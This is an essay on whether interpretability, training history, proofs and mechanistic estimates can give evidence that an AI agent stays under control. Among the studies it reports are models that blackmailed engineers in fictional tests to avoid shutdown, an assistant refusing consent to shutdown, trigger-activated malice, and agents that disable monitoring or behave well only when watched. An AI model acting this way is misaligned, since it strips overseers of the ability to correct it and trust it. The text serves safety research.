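Even if a simple algorithm matches a network's computation well, it may not be the only one that does. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Maxime Méloux and colleagues trained networks small enough that they could list every candidate explanation. The networks computed simple logical functions such as "exactly one of A and B is true". One way to compute that function is to check that at least one of A and B is true and that they aren't both true. Another is to check for A without B, then for B without A, and answer yes if either holds.

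Méloux and colleagues looked for explanations of a tiny network's behaviour in two ways. One was to isolate a part of the network that could produce the behaviour on its own, then interpret it. Several different parts qualified, and each had more than one interpretation. The other was to start with an algorithm and look for it in the activations. Several incompatible algorithms fitted the same network, and a single algorithm could fit in several places in it. If the tests can't identify a single explanation for a tiny network, there is no reason to expect them to do so for a large one.

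*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves a broader result about causal abstraction. Suppose that a network solves a task, that each layer preserves all the information about the input, and that every output is reachable from every layer. Under two further technical assumptions, every algorithm that solves the same task has a translation that makes it fit the network perfectly. Roughly, the translation can identify the input from the activations, calculate what the algorithm would do, and choose new activations that produce that output. The translation then carries out the algorithm, which may have little to do with how the network works.

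They also showed that a computer can find such translations in practice. They used sentences like "Juana and Kristi found a mango, and Kristi gave it to", which a model should complete with "Juana". The algorithm they tested identifies the repeated name and picks the other one. With a complicated enough translation, it perfectly fitted untrained Pythia language models, whose weights were still random. It also fitted trained models that were too small to learn the task, though less well. In the task with two pairs of objects, B₁ and B₂ had seemed easier to find in the early layers than in the third when the translations were simple. That difference disappeared with complicated translations, so where a variable is found can depend on how one looks for it.

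A company that receives an explanation with a score of 100% should worry, because the score doesn't show whether the developer found the agent's algorithm or trained a second network that carries out the algorithm for the agent.

### Ruling out the spurious ones

One remedy is to allow only simple translations, usually linear ones such as rotations. One reason to prefer linear ones is that each layer begins with a weighted sum, so later layers can easily use anything that has a linear form. In the experiments with Juana and Kristi, linear translations fitted well only after the model had learned the task, and their fit improved roughly as the model did. Sutter and colleagues are inclined to take this as evidence that the model stores the information linearly, but admit that they can't justify the intuition formally. Even linear translations sometimes scored higher on the task than the model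 itself, so they may have learned part of the task too.

Networks don't always store information linearly. Geiger and colleagues mention small networks that encode the order of a list by storing each item at a different scale. In August 2025, they knew of no large pre-trained language model in which anyone had found a nonlinear variable that affected behaviour, but most researchers had looked only for linear ones. Training against a probe can also push a concept into a form that no linear method detects, so this remedy is least dependable where developers have already used a probe in training.

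Another remedy is to test the explanation on cases other than those used to find it. When Sutter and colleagues trained a complicated translation on one set of names and tested it on another, it failed. This kind of test can therefore expose a translation that has only memorised its examples. The company could require the developer to fit the explanation on some servers and test it on others with different software and folder names. The company still wouldn't learn whether the explanation holds when the agent thinks nobody is watching, unless it can produce that condition for the test.

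Some researchers question whether there has to be only one explanation. Méloux and colleagues suggest that, for practical purposes, an explanation may be enough if it lets people predict and manipulate the network, which fits Woodward's view of explanation. By that standard, the company could accept two explanations of the server agent, one based on a folder score and the other on a list of rules, and staff could use whichever is easier to read.

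It's a good reply as long as the two accounts agree about everything the company relies on. But they may agree on every test and still disagree about a server without dates, or about the side effects of a repair. Having several explanations then helps, because the company can look for cases where they disagree and test those first. If nobody can safely test them, the company has to treat the disagreement as part of the risk.

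An explanation that fits almost perfectly raises a similar problem. Geiger and colleagues imagine a network that follows the algorithm for comparing pairs but gets one input wrong. They think the simple algorithm may still be a better explanation than one that includes the exception, because it lets us call the odd case a mistake and may lead to better predictions in general. But the exception may matter most for control, as with the deletion on 14 March.

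### How much understanding to aim for

Researchers who know these problems well have drawn different conclusions from them. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved away from trying to fully reverse-engineer networks, because complete understanding still seemed far out of reach and partial understanding had already proved useful. The team now chooses a concrete problem related to safety and starts with the simplest method that might solve it. It measures progress with proxy tasks, chosen so that success would convince the team that it had got closer to its goal.

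People who doubt that full reverse-engineering is necessary like to cite the audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the model's recognition that it was being tested, it showed misaligned behaviour about 8% of the time. The researchers didn't need to know how the network recognised tests or how it chose what to do next.

The team's own experience with sparse autoencoders also pushed it in this direction. It spent much of 2024 improving them, mainly by measuring how well they rebuilt activations from a small number of features, but later found it hard to say what a better score meant. It learned more from direct tests, such as whether a probe built from a few interpretable features copes better with unfamiliar data than an ordinary probe. The team had expected that it would, but this mostly turned out to be false. Nanda, who leads the team, has become pessimistic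 about the original ambition. According to Wiblin, who interviewed him, Nanda considers the most ambitious version probably dead and sees no path to understanding deeply and reliably what AI systems are thinking.

Leo Gao defends the original ambition mainly because future systems will probably be very different from current ones. He compares a fix that nobody understands to switching settings on and off in broken software until the problem goes away. Such a fix may stop working at any time, and people won't know why. Developers who know why a fix works have a better idea of which changes would break it. He also thinks many pragmatic methods will certainly fail at some point, and that their users are just hoping they will last long enough.

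Gao points to progress on small models. In 2022, researchers explained how a network completes sentences like the one about Juana with a circuit of over two dozen attention heads, which together have more than 1,500 channels. Gao and his colleagues have since explained behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. The models still showed these behaviours when the researchers replaced all activations outside the circuit with average values. A person can often understand such a circuit fully in a day. But the researchers trained these models from scratch to have few connections, so the result doesn't show that anyone can find circuits this simple in a model a company already uses. Gao hopes that by fully understanding a model on the scale of GPT-1, the first in OpenAI's GPT series, researchers would learn how to build an understandable GPT-2.

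Newer evidence also suggests that existing networks may be easier to interpret than most researchers believed. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay by Cammarata from the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that researchers gave up on individual neurons too early. They had found neurons that seemed to respond to unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars, and concluded that networks pack concepts together arbitrarily. Cammarata now thinks that design faults in an early image model and weak tools caused much of this. From a preliminary check of the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main function in each direction of their activity, and that only 2–4% remain unexplained. Many of the rest seem to have started with one function and developed related ones. For example, one neuron first detected "iy", then "diy",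 and eventually "do it yourself".

testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, finds Goodfire's work well thought through but notes that nobody outside the leading laboratories knows whether it applies to their unpublished designs. The percentages also depend on what counts as one job, as Cammarata acknowledges. If he is right, researchers could study networks directly instead of training a substitute first, which would remove one source of error from attribution graphs. They would still have to work out how the neurons act together. Jonas and Kording knew exactly what each transistor did, and that was the easy part.

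Anthropic's interpretability team, which produced the attribution graphs, has also changed its priorities. For years it aimed mainly to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable parts. In December 2026, Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, along with more basic research on how models think and generalise.

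His reasons concern urgency more than any proof that full understanding is impossible. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less informative for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Developers may therefore have to rely more on activations to catch misbehaviour. Someone also has to find out why models have attacked real people's systems and tried to cover up things they weren't allowed to do.

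Critics of this trend worry about what researchers will stop looking for. A commenter on the Google DeepMind announcement argues that people rarely make major scientific discoveries by working backwards from a practical goal, and that Newton couldn't have predicted how mechanics would change the world. Another replies that the vast majority of progress comes from smaller steps. The two views suit different control claims. If the server agent deletes something it shouldn't have, an investigator needs to find the cause, and a partial explanation may be enough. To show that nothing else in the network could cause another wrongful deletion, the developer would need an explanation much closer to what Gao wants.

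A mathematician who read Gao's essay raises a possibility between the two, that researchers might be able to explain a network separately for each small range of inputs but never find an explanation that holds for all of them. The company could then have one good explanation of how its agent handles full disks and another of how it handles failed updates, but still not know what the agent will do when both happen at once.

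## Can the training process explain the system it produced?

The server agent learned to handle full disks and failed updates in the same course of training, so the training history might help the developer predict what the agent will do when both happen at once. An explanation by origin could be that the agent clears folders readily because its training rewarded finished jobs and never penalised lost files. By Woodward's standard, this explains the behaviour if different training would have changed it. The developer chose and recorded the data and rewards, so it knows far more about this history than a biologist does about the evolution of a species.

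### A reason to expect the right model

In *Towards understanding-based safety evaluations*, Hubinger proposed that developers should show what sort of model they got and why. He was willing to accept a training rationale, which is an argument that a particular training process will produce the kind of model the developer wants. The developer therefore has to say first what it wants. "An agent that passes our tests" is too weak a description, because an agent with a hidden aim could pass them too. For the server agent, the target might be a model that preserves data because staff want it preserved, and that asks when it can't tell what they want.

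The rationale then has to connect the training process to the target. The developer might argue that pre-training taught the network what careful administrators do, that a few thousand worked examples made it imitate them, and that later training never rewarded careless shortcuts. Any of these claims could be false. For example, an automatic grader may have rewarded shortcuts it did not detect. Even if all the claims are true, the argument must still address the other models that would have earned the same rewards.

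A developer can work out much of this argument before training produces a model capable of misleading anyone.

### Removing a behaviour by deleting data

Hubinger suggested a test of whether developers understand what a model learns from its training data. Testers find a fault in the model, or even a harmless habit, and the developer must remove it using only deletions from the training data.

Suppose the agent disables any monitoring program that slows a machine down. The developer could add 500 examples of agents leaving such programs alone, and the fault would probably disappear from the tests even if nobody knew where it came from. To remove the fault by deleting training data, the developer has to find its source. The developer might suspect 2,000 forum posts that tell people to shut down any background program that uses too much memory, so it deletes them, trains the agent again and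 checks whether the fault is gone. In another run it should delete 2,000 random posts, in case any change to the data would have had the same effect.

If only the first deletion removes the fault, the developer has good evidence that the forum posts helped to cause it. But the developer has explained only one fault, which somebody had already found. If the agent has an aim that no test reveals, the developer doesn't know there is anything to delete. Hubinger wasn't sure whether passing would be either necessary or sufficient for the kind of understanding he wants.

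The test is also very expensive. A commenter noted that nobody could afford to retrain a model that had already cost as much as any institution can spend. Hubinger agreed but expected that people could find a good approximation, though he didn't have one. Developers might try unlearning, which trains a finished model to lose particular knowledge. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, examined models that had supposedly unlearned hazardous facts about cyberattacks. Most of the unlearning methods appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, so a developer who used one instead of retraining might pass the test with the fault still in the network.

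### Tracing an output to its sources

Influence functions could help the developer decide what to delete. They estimate how a model's output would change if one example had been missing from its training:

change in loss on the output ≈ (1/N) · g_out · H⁻¹ · g_z

Here N is the number of training examples, g_z and g_out are the slopes of the loss on the example and on the output with respect to the weights, and H is the curvature of the average training loss. Suppose a network has a single weight, with N = 1,000, g_z = −2, H = 4 and g_out = −3. Without the example, training would have produced a weight 2 / (1,000 × 4) = 0.0005 lower. The loss on the output would then have been 3 × 0.0005 = 0.0015 higher, making the output about 0.15% less likely.

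In a network with billions of weights, H is far too large to calculate, so researchers approximate it. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, did this for models with up to 52 billion weights. In one case, an AI assistant had refused to consent to being shut down, on the grounds that it enjoyed living and learning. The researchers looked for the pre-training passages that had most increased the probability of this answer.

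For a model with 810 million weights, the top 20 passages shared short phrases with the answer but had little to do with its meaning. One was about Anglican churches in the American colonies. For the largest model, the top passage came from a story in which a spaceship's computer, Hal, seems lonely and pleads with the crew to stay. Another described a man close to death in a desert. The largest model seems to have drawn on stories about wanting to live, and nobody could have established that from the answer alone.

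Grosse and colleagues also found that influence is usually spread over many passages, so deleting a handful would rarely remove a typical behaviour. They searched only part of the pre-training text and left out post-training, which strongly affects how an assistant behaves. Their estimates hold only for small changes to the weights, and they expect the method to miss large reorganisations during training, such as when the adding network switched from memorising sums to using a general method.

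Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, checked influence functions by deleting data. They trained small language models on up to 5.6 billion fragments of text, then trained new ones without the sentences that contained a certain grammatical pattern or supported certain facts. They kept the cases that only the original model got right, since the deleted sentences had apparently made the difference there. For each case, they counted how many of the ten sentences that influence functions ranked highest had been deleted.

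For the models trained on the most text, the best method's share was 86% for one pattern ("There are few cars") but 30% for another ("The boy hurt himself") and 35% for facts. Influence functions did better on the "himself" pattern in models trained on less text, but a keyword search scored 100% on it. Some of the misses may have been real influences, since a model can learn something about "himself" from "the boy hurt his knee". *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) tested this kind of indirect evidence by deleting the most influential sentences that lacked the pattern. This lowered accuracy more than deleting the same number of random sentences.

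The experiment on facts shows how hard it can be to remove what a model has learned by deleting training text. A model trained on Wikipedia had learned roughly 660 facts that the text supported well enough. Sindlinger and colleagues deleted the sentences they could find that named both halves of one of these facts, such as Warsaw and Poland, and many that named only one. The retrained model still got about 400 of the facts right, perhaps partly because the search had missed some wordings. It also correctly answered some questions that the first model had got wrong. With fewer mentions of Warsaw, for example, it could answer Prague instead of Warsaw when asked for the capital of the Czech Republic. Deleting forum posts may likewise leave the fault in place and change unrelated behaviour.

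### Watching structure form

Developmental interpretability studies how a network's internal parts form during training. In an early example, measurements showed that the adding network's general method emerged before its test results improved. Researchers who want formal explanations also hope to build them up as the network trains.

Much of this work uses singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed over more than two decades. It gives every solution that a network could learn a cost, roughly

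cost = n × loss + λ × ln n

where n is the number of training examples. The local learning coefficient, λ, measures how precisely the weights have to be set for the solution to work. It is low if many small changes to the weights make no difference. The theory favours the solution with the lowest cost.

*Patterning* (Wang and Murfet, 2026) applied this to small networks that judge strings of brackets. A network can check that the brackets are properly nested, or just that there are equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. Both methods are right about every string in the training data, but they disagree about ")(", which has one of each though it isn't properly nested. Since their losses are equal, the odds between them depend on λ. If λ were 20 for counting and 20.5 for nesting, then after 10,000 examples the odds would favour counting by 10,000⁰·⁵, or 100 to 1.

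Wang and Murfet estimated how each training example would affect λ for the two methods. The examples with the most effect were strings that were almost nested or had almost equal numbers. When they used these estimates to change the mix of examples and trained new networks, the share that learned each method shifted. They also sped up or delayed the growth of a known circuit in a language model with 3 million weights. In both experiments, they used a theory to choose data that would change the network's internal structure as they intended. A training rationale requires the same kind of prediction.

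The formula also gives a reason for concern. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) points out that training may prefer a simple solution that is slightly wrong. Suppose the rule "delete old folders" has a loss 0.001 higher per example than "delete folders that nobody needs", but its λ is lower by 5. After 1,000 examples, the simple rule's extra errors add 1 to its total in the formula, but its lower complexity subtracts about 35. The better rule has the lower total only after about 55,000 examples. Human values are complicated, so many simpler substitutes might nearly fit the data. But the formula describes an ideal learner that weighs all possible settings of the weights, and it is still a hypothesis that gradient descent behaves similarly.

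Researchers have applied these methods to language models with up to 6.9 billion weights and to a 9-billion-weight model that scores answers, but at that size they had no independently identified mechanism to compare their measurements with. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, provided one for a smaller model, Pythia-1B. They used interventions to find a circuit that matches brackets. Then, for 144 components at 154 points in training, they measured how steeply the loss rises when a component's weights change and how much the model's predictions depend on that component. Changes in the two measures were moderately related, with a median rank correlation of 0.51, but largely because the whole model was changing at once. Other measures were more specific to individual components.

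It would be much harder to watch a network's attitude to being monitored take shape, because nobody knows what mechanism to look for.

### What developers have failed to foresee

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported emergent misalignment, in which narrow training produces broadly bad behaviour. They trained models on insecure code, and the persona selection account explains the result by the sort of character that would write such code. A developer who read the training data beforehand would probably have predicted only that the models would write worse code.

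They also trained a model to write insecure code only when the prompt contained a certain trigger. The model became broadly malicious, but only when the trigger appeared, so ordinary tests without it would have found nothing wrong. Anyone who read the training data would at least have known there was a trigger to try. A training record can therefore reveal a danger that tests miss, even if nobody can predict everything the training will do.

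Anthropic tried to explain and fix a fault in its Claude 4 models, which sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional tests to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) considered three explanations. First, safety training might have accidentally rewarded such behaviour. Second, other training might have encouraged it. Third, safety training, which then consisted mostly of ordinary chats without tools, might have left a gap that the model filled with what it had learned about AI characters in pre-training.

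They now think the gap was largely responsible. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the test had a name other than Claude, which suggests it was partly acting outside its trained character. Changing what models learned about AI characters before post-training reduced misbehaviour, and reinforcement learning for harmlessness didn't increase it.

Kutasov and colleagues then compared ways of training Claude Sonnet 4. They measured how often it took a staged opportunity to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime:

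| Added training data | Fragments of text | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, in which the AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with more reasoning about ethics | 30 million | 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to people who face dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on about 10,000 examples of an AI refusing temptations almost identical to those in the test made little difference unless the AI also gave good reasons. The advice worked as well as 28 times as much data about the AI's own dilemmas. The quality of the advice mattered a lot, as misbehaviour rose to 19% when the researchers skipped a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave).

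Direct training can also make a test less informative. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on dilemmas like those in the test and almost never blackmailed anyone afterwards. But in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which hadn't been trained on such dilemmas.

In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and on stories about admirable AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. Such improvements lasted through later reinforcement learning. Kutasov and colleagues say that they don't fully understand why several of their methods work, and that this limits how well they can predict what the methods will do elsewhere. They also repaired the fault by adding data, which Hubinger's test wouldn't allow.

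OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) reports a less encouraging result from midtraining, an extra stage between pre-training and post-training. It describes three versions of a model about the size of o4-mini. One learned from 230,000 documents about AIs that behave well, one from 230,000 about AIs that behave badly, and one skipped midtraining. All three then learned to reason about maths, code and other problems, without any safety training.

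On multiple-choice questions similar to the documents, the models ranked in the expected order. On most conversation tests, documents about good AIs and bad AIs had about the same effect, and the models trained on them did at least as well as the model trained on neither. On simulated agent tasks, the three models were indistinguishable on average. In a test of concern for people's long-term wellbeing, the model trained on documents about bad AIs did better than the one trained on documents about good AIs. OpenAI has no good explanation for this, but suggests that both sets of documents may have made the models more sensitive to the issue, so that they learned good behaviour more easily later.

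The results are compatible. Blackmail was one of the few tests where the good documents helped OpenAI's model more than the bad ones did. Anthropic's documents described Claude's own character and were followed by training for harmlessness, while OpenAI's were about other AIs and were followed by training for problem solving. But developers found out which combination worked by running the experiments. In *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026), two models went through identical alignment training but ended up with different values because they had earlier been trained on different documents about how they should behave. A rationale that covers only the last stage of training can therefore lead to the wrong conclusion about the resulting model, even if everything in it is true.

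In December 2026, Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The training on advice is an exception, and a developer would like to know beforehand which of its other methods will generalize.

### Good behaviour for the wrong reason

Anyone with a complete record of training, including every example, their order and the random starting weights, could in principle repeat the training and get the same network. But that would give them a second copy of the network and no better idea of what it will do. A shorter record, such as a description of the data and rewards, fits many possible networks. For example, the same data can produce a network that adds numbers by the clock method or one that uses the pizza method. Likewise, both kinds of bracket checker can come from the same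 data.

Reinforcement learning has a more specific problem. In its simplest form, it changes each weight according to

w ← w + η · R · ∂ log p / ∂w

where p is the probability that the network gave to the action it took and R is the reward. Suppose one version of the server agent leaves its monitoring on because staff want it on, and another does so because it thinks they are watching. Both take the same action and earn the same reward. Training then strengthens whatever produced the action in each, including the second agent's habit of checking for observers.

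The developer could try to separate them with examples on which they differ, as Wang and Murfet did with the bracket methods. It could set up jobs that seem unobserved and penalise any agent that switches off its monitoring. But any job that produces a reward has been scored by something, so this test can catch the second agent only if it wrongly believes that nobody is watching. If it isn't fooled, it behaves well and earns its reward as before. If it is fooled, the penalty may change its aim or only make it more careful.

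Good results so far can't show which of these has happened. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Hubinger calls most current language models pretty well aligned but is still very worried about future ones.

A thousand nights of good behaviour wouldn't change the odds that the server agent wants a backup rather than a green light, but a theory that predicted how often training produces each goal could supply the starting odds. Researchers have tried to use singular learning theory to make this kind of prediction for two ways of checking brackets, where they can write down both solutions and see which one a network has learned. For the server agent, the developer would have to list the goals that fit the training record, including any nobody has thought of, and estimate how strongly training favours each.

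## Could a proof or a formal estimate do the work, even if no human can read it?

Any list of goals that fit the server agent's training record may leave out its actual goal. A proof that the agent can't destroy customer data would make the list unnecessary, because the proof would hold whatever the agent's goal was. Computers can check proofs far too long for anyone to read, so the company might not need to understand the agent at all, though it would still have to say exactly what the proof is about.

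### A world model, a specification and a verifier

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) want developers of powerful AI systems to provide quantitative safety guarantees and meet standards at least as strict as those for aircraft and nuclear power plants. They point out that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that better theory later helped engineers bring the failure rate below 0.4% per decade.

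Their approach has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces either a proof that the system meets the specification or an upper limit on the probability that it fails to, in the world the model describes.

For the server agent, the world model would cover the disks, the backups and what each command does to them, which a proof about the network's outputs alone would leave out. The specification might require that at least one readable copy of every customer record always exists. The verifier would have to show that nothing the agent does can violate this requirement, or that the chance of a violation is below 1 in 10,000.

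In Dalrymple and colleagues' proposal, nobody has to understand the agent's network if the verifier checks each command before it runs. But people do have to trust the world model, so ideally they should be able to understand it.

They also need a specification that a computer can apply. Engineers already write these for aircraft controllers and medical devices. A specification that rules out harmful advice from a chatbot is much harder to write, because whether advice causes harm depends on many facts about the person who follows it. The specification could instead forbid advice that the chatbot believes to be harmful, but the verifier would then need a reliable way to read the chatbot's beliefs.

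Critics object that the world is too complex for any such model, so a proof would cover the specification and the model but not the world. For example, if the model doesn't include faulty disk controllers, the proof remains valid even when a faulty controller corrupts every copy of the data.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the guarantee can allow for errors in the model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system that provably meets the specification in the model will meet it in reality for n steps with probability at least

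(1 − ε)ⁿ

Suppose each of the agent's 2,000 jobs in three months counts as one step. If ε is one in a million, the chance of a violation could be as high as 0.2%, 20 times what the strong claim allows. To support that claim, the model must be wrong on no more than about one job in 20 million.

They add that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. That is a good reply to anyone who would rather rely on testing. They also argue that an AI system can be dangerous only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, and that if it can, sufficiently accurate models of the world must be possible. This argument is less convincing, because the agent needs to understand only one route to the backups, while the verifier has to cover all of them.

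People are especially hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the model could allow for a range of human behaviour, and that the verifier could check the specification against all of it. This is cautious, but if the range includes an administrator who wipes the disks by hand, no proof about the agent can guarantee that the data is safe.

### Shorter proofs from better explanations

The verifier may also have to prove something about the network itself, for example if the agent acts too quickly for anything to check each command. It can't try every input, because there are about 10³⁰ possible alerts of just ten words. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) tested whether an explanation of a network makes such a proof shorter.

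Researchers trained 151 small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to pick the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each network has about 8,300 weights, and their average accuracy is 99.92%. A network gives more attention to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of 1, and answers with the number that gets the most attention. Given 7, 12, 30 and 31, it puts about 77% of its attention on 31 and 23% on 30, so it answers 31.

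Running the network on all 64⁴ (about 17 million) possible inputs proves its exact accuracy without any understanding. The shorter proofs use the explanation to cover many inputs at once. For example, Gross and colleagues showed that if a network is right about certain inputs containing at most three different numbers, it must also be right about inputs that combine them. Wherever the explanation leaves something out, the proof uses the worst case.

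| What the proof uses | Operations | Accuracy it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (it checks every input) | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| How the network divides into separate paths | 34 million | 95.3% |
| The full explanation | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The full explanation, combined more crudely | 2 million | 34.9% |

The second proof takes about 4 million times less computation than the first, and its guarantee is less than five percentage points weaker. Across 102 versions of the proof, those that used more of the explanation tended to be shorter. Among proofs of the same length, Gross and colleagues found tighter guarantees for the networks that the explanation fitted more closely. Proof is therefore a strict test of an explanation, because a poor explanation leads to a weak guarantee, though still a true one.

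Assuming the worst about many small errors soon makes a proof's guarantee useless. Suppose two parts of a network add 5 and −4 to the right answer's score on one kind of input, and −3 and 6 on another. The total is never below 1. But a proof that considers the parts separately has to add their lowest values, −3 and −4, so it can guarantee only that the total is at least −7. In the real networks, Gross and colleagues approximated several tables of weights one at a time and got an error limit orders of magnitude larger than the actual error. They suspect there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up from layer to layer.

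Gross and colleagues repeated the work on 604 more networks that choose a number from lists of other lengths, but left larger models and other kinds of layer for future work. Full explanations were still limited to tiny trained networks in January 2026, when the Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* presented networks with 8 to 1,408 weights as hard test cases. Gross and colleagues suggested replacing worst-case proofs with estimates that are right in typical cases.

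### Estimates in place of proofs

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded that project, considers proof too strict a standard for large networks. It wants what mathematicians call heuristic arguments, which give a reasoned estimate that someone can later improve. For example, a number N near a million has about a 1 in 14 chance of being prime. If the chance that N + 2 is prime didn't depend on whether N is, both would be prime about 1 time in 190. But the two aren't quite independent, because if N is odd, so is N + 2. Accounting for this explains part of the pattern and improves the estimate.

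ARC now prefers the term "mechanistic estimate" for a prediction of a network's behaviour deduced from its structure. It used to call such a prediction a "heuristic explanation".

Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* describes a use for such an estimate. Suppose a slow but careful program C examines a model's output and returns 1 if it is catastrophic and 0 otherwise. A developer could then train the model to make catastrophes as rare as possible, while a second process looked for the inputs most likely to cause them. But the developer would need to know how often C returns 1, and if catastrophes are very rare, running the model on random inputs will almost never produce one.

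Now suppose someone studies C and finds that it returns 1 only when three conditions all hold. In the server agent's case, these might be that it deletes live data, wipes the backup and silences the alert. Suppose they also establish from the structure of the model that the three conditions are independent, and that each has a probability of one in a million. Then

P(catastrophe) = 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸

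The developer needs about a million samples to measure each probability, or 3 million altogether. Estimating a probability of 10⁻¹⁸ directly would require about 10¹⁸ samples, which would take more than 30 years at a billion samples a second.

This result depends on the conditions being independent. If the agent has a hidden aim that leads it to do all three things whenever it does one, the probability of a catastrophe is 10⁻⁶, a trillion times higher than if they were independent. The 3 million samples would look much the same in both cases. The explanation therefore has to show that nothing in the network makes the conditions occur together, which is the difficult part.

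### The matching sampling principle

ARC has turned its hope into a conjecture called the matching sampling principle. Roughly, it holds that a method that reasons from a network's structure can always do at least as well as random sampling, if someone gives it the right explanation. The precise version uses these symbols:

- M_θ is a network of type M with weights θ.
- c is a context, and x is a random input to the network in that context.
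- π is the explanation.
- ε is the error that people will tolerate.
- G is the estimator, a procedure that takes θ, π, c and ε and returns a number.

The principle says that every type of network has an estimator G, and that for any weights θ there is an explanation π whose length is at most proportional to that of θ. For every ε, G must take no longer than about 1/ε² runs of the network. Its error must also satisfy

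average over c of (G(θ, π, c, ε) − average over x of M_θ(c, x))² ≤ ε² × average over c of the variance of M_θ(c, x)

The right-hand side is the error that sampling would give. The squared error of an average of N random samples is typically their variance divided by N, and here N is 1/ε². With ε = 0.01, G must do at least as well as 10,000 samples in about the time it takes to run them. Finally, G must be mechanistic.

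ARC's first version had no context c, which left an obvious loophole, since the explanation could contain the answer and G could copy it out. With contexts, the same explanation has to serve for every question. For the server agent, c could describe how a server is set up and x could be a night's alerts. If describing a set-up takes 300 bits, there are 2³⁰⁰ possible set-ups, and no explanation the size of the network could list an answer for each.

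ARC aims only to match sampling because some behaviour has no structure to exploit. It expects to do much better on trained networks, which have plenty of structure. In one of its examples, a circuit takes 100 bits as input, but only the first 10 affect its output. By chance, it returns 1 for 49% of the 1,024 combinations of those 10 bits. The explanation should mention only that the other 90 bits don't matter. G can then check all 1,024 combinations and get the exact answer, whereas sampling would need about 10,000 runs just to distinguish 49% from 50%.

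The principle is only that a good explanation exists, so ARC has a second version about finding one. In this version, an algorithm builds up π as the network's weights change during training, and it takes about as long as the training itself. A network with an explanation would cost developers roughly twice as much, which ARC calls a small price for avoiding catastrophe.

### What "mechanistic" rules out

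Suppose a mechanistic estimator, G, has an argument suggesting that a network's average output is 0. G then runs the network on 100 of its 2ⁿ possible inputs and gets 1 every time. Sampling would give an estimate of about 1. G has to return 100/2ⁿ, which for n = 100 is about 8 × 10⁻²⁹, because the 100 results give no structural reason to expect the same output on the other inputs. If the network does return 1 on every input, ARC believes there is a short explanation of why, and G may return 1 only after receiving that explanation.

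In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center states the rule as never assuming that unobserved behaviour resembles observed behaviour. The rule also applies inside the network. If two neurons were active together on 100 samples, a mechanistic estimator must not assume that they usually are. It can examine randomly chosen inputs, as long as it draws no conclusions from them about the rest.

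This makes sense for a system that may behave differently when people test it, though it seems a perverse way to learn about the world in general. The server agent's 1,000 good nights would give such an estimator almost no evidence about the next one. The same researcher wants to break a network into pieces that are each too simple to deceive anyone and can't work together to do it. He points out that no single neuron can be deceptive, but the deception could still lie in how the neurons interact.

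### Networks with random weights

ARC began with untrained networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimated the average output, over random inputs, of multilayer perceptrons with random weights. Multilayer perceptrons are simple networks in which every unit in a layer receives every output of the previous layer.

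A single unit's average output can be calculated without running any inputs. Suppose two inputs vary independently along bell curves with mean 0 and variance 1, and the unit multiplies them by 0.6 and 0.8 and adds the results. The sum also follows a bell curve, with mean 0 and variance 0.6² + 0.8² = 1. If the unit then replaces negative sums with zero, its average output is exactly 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. An estimate from averaging 10,000 samples would typically be off by about 0.006.

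In later layers, the numbers no longer follow exact bell curves, so the method tracks quantities called cumulants. The first cumulants are the averages, the next are the variances and covariances, and higher ones measure how far the numbers depart from bell curves. The method computes each layer's cumulants from the previous layer's, and it gets more accurate if it tracks more of them.

For networks with 256 units per layer, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers (the layers between input and output) and 10 to 100 with four. With eight hidden layers, they began to do worse than sampling when they tracked cumulants up to the fourth order. Wu and colleagues proved that for any fixed number of layers, their method beats sampling once the layers are wide enough, at least for units that apply a polynomial. ARC has since launched a public contest to improve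 on the eight-layer result, with at least $100,000 in prizes.

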